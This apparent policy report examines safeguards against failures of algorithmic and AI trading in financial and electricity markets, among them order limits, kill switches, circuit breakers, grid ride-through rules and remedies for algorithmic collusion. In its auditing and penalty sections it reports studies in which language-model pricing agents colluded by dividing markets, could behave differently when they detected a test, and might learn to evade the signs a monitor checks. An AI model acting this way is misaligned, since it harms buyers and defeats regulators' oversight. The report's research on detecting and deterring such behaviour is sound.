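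Systems for collecting and sharing incident data should be in place before an incident happens. After the Iberian blackout, the panel recommended more phasor measurement units with automatic detection of oscillations, and drills to ensure that companies can deliver standardised data within 24 hours. It also recommended that operators investigate every unexpected plant disconnection, even if nothing else goes wrong. At least ten of the disconnections on 28 April broke the rules, and routine checks might have found some of the faulty settings behind them earlier. Markets could share incident data in the same way, but preferably with the regulator rather than with competitors, who could use it to coordinate.

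Detecting collusion requires evidence of how a program would respond to a rival's move, which ordinary market data rarely contain. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) proposes a method that uses only prices. It compares the distributions of the prices that two learning programs charge. If 70% of one seller's prices are below €50 but only 40% of the other's are, the gap is 0.3, and a standard statistical test shows whether chance could explain it. The next step is to check how far prices are from the competitive level. The method needs little data, but it assumes that both programs use Q-learning, which a regulator would first have to establish.

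Screens of this kind would also produce many false alarms if collusion is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 pairs of programs collude, and a test catches nine of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The regulator then has about 59 flagged pairs, of which about 50 are not colluding. That error rate is acceptable for deciding whom to investigate but not for imposing fines.

An auditor with access to the programs can do better. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) maps what happens if every program always takes the action it rates highest. Each state of the market then leads to exactly one next state, so an auditor could start where one seller has just cut its price and follow the map to see whether a price war results. The auditor would not need to know customers' demand or how the programs were trained, but firms would have to reveal their strategies, which they have good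 commercial reasons to keep secret.

Auditors could instead test the agents themselves by simulating a deviation, as Tran and Yu did. Lee and Park also recommend testing agents with hypothetical moves by competitors, but warn that an agent might change its reasoning if it detects the test. Breeden cites evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use. An auditor could make the test harder to recognise by replaying an ordinary trading day and changing only one rival's order.

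## Which safeguards exist, and how well do they work?

People can't check every trading order, and in Spain they had 19 seconds to stop a cascade on the power grid, so most safeguards are automatic. In finance, firms must block mistaken orders, and exchanges halt trading after a large fall. Engineers can't halt a grid, so they spread out automatic reactions and try to keep equipment connected. The rules for a single faulty program are the most developed. Remedies for tacit collusion have been tried mainly in simulations.

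### Blocking an order before it reaches the exchange

A pre-trade limit is a check that a firm's system runs on each order before sending it. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, lists five kinds. A price collar rejects orders too far from the market price. One limit caps an order's value and another caps its size. A message limit restricts how many orders and cancellations a program can send, and a throttle disables a strategy that has been repeated too often.

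ESMA wrote the briefing after a review prompted by the 2022 flash crash, which began with Citigroup's mistyped order. The trader was able to override the warnings. ESMA calls such warnings soft blocks and recommends them only as an addition to hard blocks, which firms must have. Traders can't lift a hard block by themselves or with a colleague's consent, and changing one requires a review that involves risk and compliance staff.

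A limit on order size can fail when a program splits a large order into smaller pieces. If a firm allows no order above $10 million and a program splits a mistaken $2 billion order into 1,000 pieces of $2 million, every piece passes. ESMA therefore expects firms to check the original order, each piece and the running total. A check on the running total should also have stopped Knight Capital's server, which kept sending pieces after it had filled the customers' orders.

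These limits do little about joint behaviour. If 50 firms each send a reasonable order to sell the same share, all 50 pass. ESMA also considers it good practice for firms to update their limits during the day as conditions change. That makes sense for one firm, but many firms using similar formulas could all tighten their limits and pull back at the same moment, as they did in May 2010.

### Who must have these controls?

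In the United States, the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, the market-access rule, which places the duty on brokers that trade directly on an exchange or let customers do so through them. These brokers must document and maintain controls that limit their financial exposure. The rule's wider purpose includes protecting "the stability of the financial system", as quoted in *Market Access* by FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body. Brokers must also test the controls periodically to support a yearly certification by the chief executive, according to FINRA's *Market Access Rule*.

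The rule was already in force when Knight's program went wrong in 2012. The SEC fined Knight $12 million the following year, in its first case under the rule. Knight had lost nearly 40 times as much on the trades, so a firm would have had a strong reason to avoid the error even without the fine.

The EU's main rules for any investment firm that trades by algorithm are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017). They require checks before an order, live monitoring by both the trader and independent risk staff, and checks after the trade. Firms must also test whether their systems could handle twice the volume of their busiest period in the past six months.

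In its non-binding briefing, ESMA applies these rules to newer technology. It suggests that firms consider retesting a program after they retrain its machine-learning component, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a major change. It also says firms should take AI-generated trading signals into account when they set their limits. The EU's AI Act does not currently class algorithmic trading as high-risk, but its list of high-risk uses is reviewed every year.

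A firm that rents its algorithm remains "fully and solely responsible" for following the rules, and must be able to suspend the algorithm without the supplier's consent. These requirements give each firm a reason to check its own copy, but they don't make anyone responsible for the combined effect when 40 firms run the same algorithm.

### Kill switches

Under the Commission's regulation, a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange it uses. It must also be able to trace each order to an algorithm and a trader. That would have helped Knight's staff, who didn't know which program was at fault. A companion regulation, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), requires trading venues to set rules on their members' duty to operate a kill switch.

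A kill switch cancels orders but can't reverse completed trades. When Knight's program stopped, the firm had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold short another $3.15 billion. It still had to get out of those positions.

Using a kill switch can hurt other traders. A market maker that cancels its quotes protects itself but removes liquidity, and if several do so at the same time, the next seller finds few buyers. Firms don't have to publish when they use their kill switches, so outsiders can't easily tell how often the switches prevent harm or add to it.

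### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker stops the whole market, so it can interrupt selling by many programs at once even when no single program is faulty. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's investor guide, *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, describes the American halts, and Webull's *What are Circuit Breakers* gives the percentage falls in the S&P 500 that trigger them. Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026) describes the Korean rules.

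| Market | Change from previous close | Halt |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 7% or 13% fall | 15 minutes, but none from 15:25 onwards |
| United States | 20% fall | Rest of the day |
| South Korea | 8% or 15% fall | 20 minutes, then a 10-minute auction |
| South Korea | 20% fall | Rest of the day |
| China, January 2016 | 5% rise or fall | 15 minutes |
| China, January 2016 | 7% rise or fall | Rest of the day |

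In 2010, the US rule halted trading only if the Dow fell 10%, so it did not stop the Flash Crash. *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers part 1* (2020), a blog post by the US stock exchange IEX, describes a consensus that a halt would have been better. After the crash, regulators lowered the thresholds and switched to the S&P 500. That index was down more than 8% at its lowest point on 6 May 2010, enough to trigger the first halt under today's rule.

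Individual US shares also have a moving price band. For most large companies, it extends 5% above and below the average price of the previous five minutes. If the price reaches the edge and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses. With Accenture at $39.98, the band would have prevented trades below about $38, including the ones at a cent. But the band follows the price, so a steady fall can avoid triggering a pause. A share that lost 1% every minute would stay about 2.5% below its five-minute average, within the band, and would be down 26% after half an hour.

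### Do prices rush towards a halt?

Traders who fear a halt may sell before it begins, which brings it closer. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. Suppose a fund has to sell today and expects to lose a fraction *c* of the shares' value if the market closes first. If the chance of closure is *q*, selling now is worthwhile at any discount up to

$$d = q \times c$$

If *c* is 8% and the chance of closure is 10%, the fund would accept a price 0.8% lower. If the market falls further and the chance rises to 50%, it would accept a price 4% lower. Its sale then pushes the price closer to the threshold, which gives other funds the same reason to sell quickly.

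China's rule made this incentive unusually strong, because after the first halt a further move of only two percentage points closed the market for the day. Within four trading days in January 2016, the market hit both levels twice and lost more than 10%, and regulators then suspended the rule. The economist Hui Chen told MIT Sloan that circuit-breaker design had relied "largely on intuition and trial and error".

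The evidence from the United States is more favourable. The first-level halt took effect four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that prices seemed to fall faster as the decline approached 7%, which fits the magnet effect. But it also quoted the New York Stock Exchange's finding that on three of the four days the market stayed near that level for most of the rest of the session. On 16 March, it later fell almost twice as far.

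The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, studied trades and quotes from the same days and found that traders held back from aggressive orders just before the halts, and that selling pressure eased afterwards. Its members run the halts, so it has an interest in the result. But another study, *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, also concluded that the halts helped steady the market. Volatility and spreads rose immediately after trading resumed, but so did volume, and investors bought more of the hardest-hit shares.

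Four halts in one month are too few to settle whether a halt threshold draws prices toward it (the "magnet effect"). A fast fall just before 7% is also weak evidence of this effect, since a market has to be falling quickly to reach that threshold. Still, the contrast with China suggests that the distance between thresholds matters, and that closing for the day is riskier than a short pause.

### Stopping only the programs

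South Korea has a milder measure, called a *sidecar*, that comes close to a market-wide stop for bots. When futures on its main share index fall at least 5% for a minute, the exchange suspends program trading for five minutes while people can keep trading. The Korea Times' *KRX activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) describes a sidecar on 5 November, during the sell-off after the US midterm elections.

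Lee (2026) reports in *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* that the exchange had used the sidecar 43 times on the main market by 30 July, compared with 26 times in 2008. Industry officials told Lee that shares had often kept falling until the full circuit breaker stopped them. On 28 July, for example, the index opened 5.26% lower and the sidecar came into force, but the fall soon passed 8% and triggered a market halt. Trading was halted again the next day, for the eighth time that year, according to *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (The Korea Times, 2026). By September, Im (2026) was describing growing doubts about the sidecar in *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?*.

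The Korean exchange has used sidecars, which stop program trading for five minutes, far more often than full halts, so most sidecars were not followed by a full halt. That doesn't show that they worked, because some of those falls would have stopped anyway and the exchange also uses sidecars when prices jump. The Korean record does show that a sidecar can't reverse a fall when people also want to sell.

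The Bank of England is considering a similar safeguard for AI agents. In June, Breeden raised the possibility of an emergency brake on the whole market in case faulty AI models caused a meltdown, but only as a question for research.

Such a stop would first need a way to identify the agents. Stopping all algorithms would be far too broad, because ESMA now considers professional trading without them an exception, and the stop would also remove market makers. Stopping every agent built on one faulty model would be more precise, but orders don't currently include the model's name, and an AI agent may only supply a signal that ordinary software turns into orders. Even a precise stop could leave many funds with half-finished trades, such as a purchase whose matching sale never went through.

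### Rules for energy-trading programs

Since a revision in 2024, REMIT, the EU's regulation on wholesale energy markets, has included rules for algorithmic trading that resemble those for finance. A company that trades energy by algorithm must set suitable trading limits, prevent mistaken orders, test and monitor its systems and plan for their failure. It must also tell its national regulator and ACER that it trades this way, and the regulator can demand details of its strategies and limits. The register built from these notifications has only 671 names, so it probably omits many companies.

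REMIT's controls apply to orders, but some grid problems don't involve orders. For example, the controls would not prevent overshoot like that in the Belgian simulation, which depends on the price formula and on how fast batteries can change their output.

### Why nobody can pause a grid

An exchange can halt trading because unfilled orders can wait. A grid operator has to supply power continuously, because customers' lights and machines are always drawing it and the wires store almost none. The operator can cut off some customers to protect the rest, but cutting off everyone would be a blackout.

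Operators can suspend electricity trading while the grid keeps running. On 15 June 2022, the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) suspended spot trading across the National Electricity Market for the first time. A long run of high prices had triggered an automatic price cap of A$300 per MWh, a kind of circuit breaker. Many coal and gas plants could not cover their costs at that price and withdrew their offers. This made the shortage of offers worse, so AEMO had to order plants to run. The suspension lasted about nine days. The power stayed on because AEMO could direct generation itself and there were rules for compensating the plants' owners.

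Since the grid has to keep running, engineers try to prevent large numbers of devices from reacting at once. In Britain, the Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021 require new home and workplace car chargers to wait for a random time, by default up to 10 minutes, before a scheduled start or change in charging rate. The limit can be extended remotely to 30 minutes. Drivers can override the delay, and it doesn't apply when a charger is responding to a request to help the grid.

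If *N* chargers of power *P* start at random within *D* minutes, demand rises by

$$\frac{N \times P}{D}$$

a minute on average. The 200,000 cars in the earlier example would add 1,400 MW almost instantly at midnight. With delays of up to 10 minutes they add 140 MW a minute, and with delays of up to 30 minutes only 47 MW. Demand still ends up 1,400 MW higher, but power plants have time to follow.

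A random delay before charging doesn't inconvenience a sleeping driver, and it works without any communication between chargers. Spreading out orders in a market is harder to arrange. A trader who waits ten minutes may get a worse price than a rival who doesn't, so few firms would volunteer for a random delay, even if they would all benefit from one that applied to everyone.

### Keeping equipment connected

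Germany once required all rooftop solar panels to disconnect as soon as the grid frequency rose above 50.2 Hz. This shared setting was harmless while there were few panels, but by about 2011, several gigawatts could have disconnected at the same instant on a sunny day, more than the 3,000 MW of containment reserve for all of continental Europe. That would have turned a small surplus of power into a large shortage. The government ordered roughly 300,000 existing installations to be adjusted so that they disconnect at different frequencies. Newer ones reduce their output gradually as the frequency rises.

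Other rules require equipment to *ride through* a disturbance, which means staying connected until it passes. In the EU, the largest wind and solar plants must stay connected when a fault cuts the voltage at their connection to zero for about 0.15 seconds. These requirements work only if the installed equipment is set to meet them. Spain had such requirements, but some plants still disconnected too early.

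Ride-through is harder for data centres. Under an industry guideline, computer equipment should survive a total loss of voltage for 20 milliseconds, or a dip to 70% of normal for half a second. In Virginia in 2024, the voltage fell to 25–40% of normal for up to 66 milliseconds, so the computers needed their batteries. A sensible rule would let a data centre use its batteries during the dip but require it to return to grid power soon afterwards. Operators would have to change their software and perhaps buy equipment that tolerates repeated switching. An overly strict rule could expose costly computers to damage.

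### Why competition law requires an agreement

US law bans contracts and conspiracies that restrain trade. EU law bans agreements and "concerted practices", which still require some contact between competitors. Matching a rival's price is not enough to break either law. Suppose two petrol stations face each other and each owner can see the other's sign. A court can punish the owners for agreeing to charge the same price, but it can't reasonably order them to ignore each other's signs.

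Antitrust law is easy to apply to software when people use it to carry out an agreed plan. In 2015 a poster seller pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing prices on Amazon with competitors, who had agreed to use pricing software to do it. There is no such agreement to find when programs learn by themselves not to undercut each other. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) cites legal scholars who argue that such programs blur the line between parallel conduct and agreement.

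Shared software falls between these cases. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, hotel guests in Las Vegas sued over pricing software that several hotels had licensed from one supplier. A US appeals court rejected the claim in August 2025 because separately licensing the same software did not by itself restrain competition between the hotels. The outcome can differ if the supplier pools its customers' confidential data. The US Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024, alleging that its software used landlords' confidential data to recommend rents to their competitors. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using competing landlords' confidential data to set rents and train its models only on data at least a year old.

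These American cases suggest that an investigator looking at Australia's batteries should ask whether a supplier's program uses one owner's private plans to write another's bids. If it does, the case is much stronger. A claim would be hard to win if the program uses only public bids and each owner's own data, even if all the supplier's batteries hold back together. Eschenbaum's data can't show which information the program uses.

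Energy regulators can also use REMIT, which bans market manipulation by a single company, even without an agreement with others. Under ACER's guidance, this can include withholding available power to raise the price. But a battery owner can plausibly defend holding back energy by arguing that it may be worth more in an hour, which a power plant owner usually can't.

### Public rules and automatic fines

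Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested whether penalties that do not require proof of an agreement could discourage AI agents from colluding. They simulated a market in which two language-model agents each decided how much of two products to sell. The agents could collude by dividing the market, with each selling one product and leaving the other to its rival.

The researchers tried three arrangements, with 90 runs of each. Some agents had no rules about collusion. Others had a written ban in their instructions. The rest faced a public rulebook and a program that enforced it. This program looked for signs such as one firm dominating a product or both firms changing their output together. It first issued a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and finally a suspension. Firms could earn their way back to good standing. The basic condition for deterrence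 is

$$p \times S \ge \Delta\pi$$

where *p* is the chance of a penalty, *S* its cost and Δπ the extra profit from colluding. If collusion earns $300 more per round and the program catches half of it, the penalty must cost at least $600.

| Result | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe market division | 50.0% of runs | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Strong or severe market division | 71.1% of runs | 68.9% | 24.4% |
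| Average score from 0 (none) to 4 (severe) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Firms' total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

A written ban had no reliable effect on how much the agents divided the market between them, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents did so more with the ban than without it. Enforced rules reduced market division in all six combinations of models. Pairs of different models colluded about as much as identical ones, so a wider choice of suppliers would not have solved the problem here.

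The reduction is large, but the study measured collusion by much the same signs the enforcement program looked for. Agents that learned to avoid those signs would score well even if they found another way to keep prices high. Fines also caused some of the fall in profit, so that fall doesn't show how much buyers gained. The program issued 427 fines and acted in 81 of the 90 runs, so it corrected collusion more often than it prevented it. The researchers acknowledge that fixed thresholds invite gaming and that a test with two firms is narrow.

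### Fines, warnings and a new competitor

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) used a different market, in which two agents built on the model DeepSeek-V3.1 set prices for 300 rounds. The main results come from agents instructed not to undermine profitability. On the paper's index, 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

| Measure | Index | Runs above the competitive price |
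|---|---|---|
| None | 0.569 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning that someone is monitoring the market | 0.242 | 6 of 7 |
| Hidden penalty based on past overcharging | 0.080 | 3 of 7 |
| Third seller with random prices | −0.367 | 0 of 7 |

The penalty subtracted an expected fine from each agent's profit:

$$\tilde{\pi} = \pi - \phi X$$

Here *X* is the overcharging the agent has built up, and φ is the chance of detection, which increases with the market price. The agents weren't given this formula and observed only that high prices paid less than they otherwise would. Garra based the design on a model by the economist Joseph Harrington, in which damages that grow with the overcharge lower the price a cartel eventually charges, but a fixed fine doesn't change it because the fine is the same regardless of the overcharge's size.

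The third seller had the greatest effect, although its prices averaged roughly the old competitive level. Garra adjusted the index for the extra seller, but prices still fell below the new competitive benchmark, so the drop was more than a return to normal competition. A regulator also can't easily create a real competitor.

Changing the agents' instructions also worked surprisingly well. Agents told that lower prices usually sell more averaged −0.166 on the index without any regulation. But a firm has little reason to choose that wording if gentler competition earns it more. Garra's warning also did better than the written ban in the other experiment, but each result comes from one model and seven runs, so it is unclear whether the difference would persist in further tests. Penalties were more effective than words in both experiments.

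To apply either penalty to a real market, someone would have to estimate the competitive price. That may be possible for electricity, since Eschenbaum could re-run Australia's market with different bids. It is much harder for shares, where traders disagree about what a company is worth. A regulator would also need new legal powers to fine firms for high prices alone, and could punish a firm for charging more during a real shortage if the estimate were wrong.

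### Comparing the measures

| Measure | Failure it addresses | Main cost or side effect | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limits | Mistaken orders from one firm | Blocks some valid trades in volatile markets | Trading firms and brokers |
| Kill switch | A program already out of control | Leaves unwanted positions and removes liquidity | Trading firms and exchanges |
| Circuit breaker | Selling by many firms at once | Traps sellers and may hasten the fall | Exchanges and financial regulators |
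| Stop for AI agents | Faulty behaviour shared by many agents | May remove market makers, hard to target | Regulators, exchanges and firms |
| Random start delays | Many devices switching at once | A few minutes' wait | Governments and manufacturers |
| Ride-through rules | Cascades of disconnections | Better equipment, inspections and some risk of damage | Grid operators, regulators and owners |
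| Penalties for collusive results | Learned restraint | May punish legitimate high prices | Legislators and regulators |

Random delays offer the best value in this list because they cost little and don't rely on anyone detecting a problem. They suit charging, heating and other uses that can wait, but would be useless for containment reserve, which has to respond within seconds.

### Industry's case against further rules

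Trading firms already have strong reasons to control their programs, since a mistake like Knight's can ruin them. ESMA's review found that most investment firms had built pre-trade limits into their trading, but that their practices differed widely and were not always robust. This is an argument for better supervision, though not necessarily for new law.

In 2015 the CFTC, the US futures regulator, proposed that many algorithmic traders register and keep their source code available for inspection. Firms objected that the code was their most valuable secret, that a leak could ruin them and that detailed technical rules would quickly become outdated. The CFTC withdrew the proposal in 2020 and instead adopted three general principles for exchanges. The objection about secrecy was reasonable, but a regulator can learn a lot without the code. It could test how a program responds to simulated orders,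 or ask the firm only which supplier's model the program uses.

Compliance also costs small firms more, relative to their size, than large ones. If strict rules drove away small market makers and battery owners, the market would depend on fewer programs, and investors might lose some of the savings that algorithms brought to trading. Firms can also argue that regulators should not act against unproven collusion, since even Eschenbaum's study doesn't establish that any program learned to collude.

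The case for leaving firms alone is good where a firm bears the losses from its own errors. It is weaker where the risk comes from firms' systems acting together, because a firm cannot tell from its own records that its settings match its rivals', and most of the damage would fall on others.
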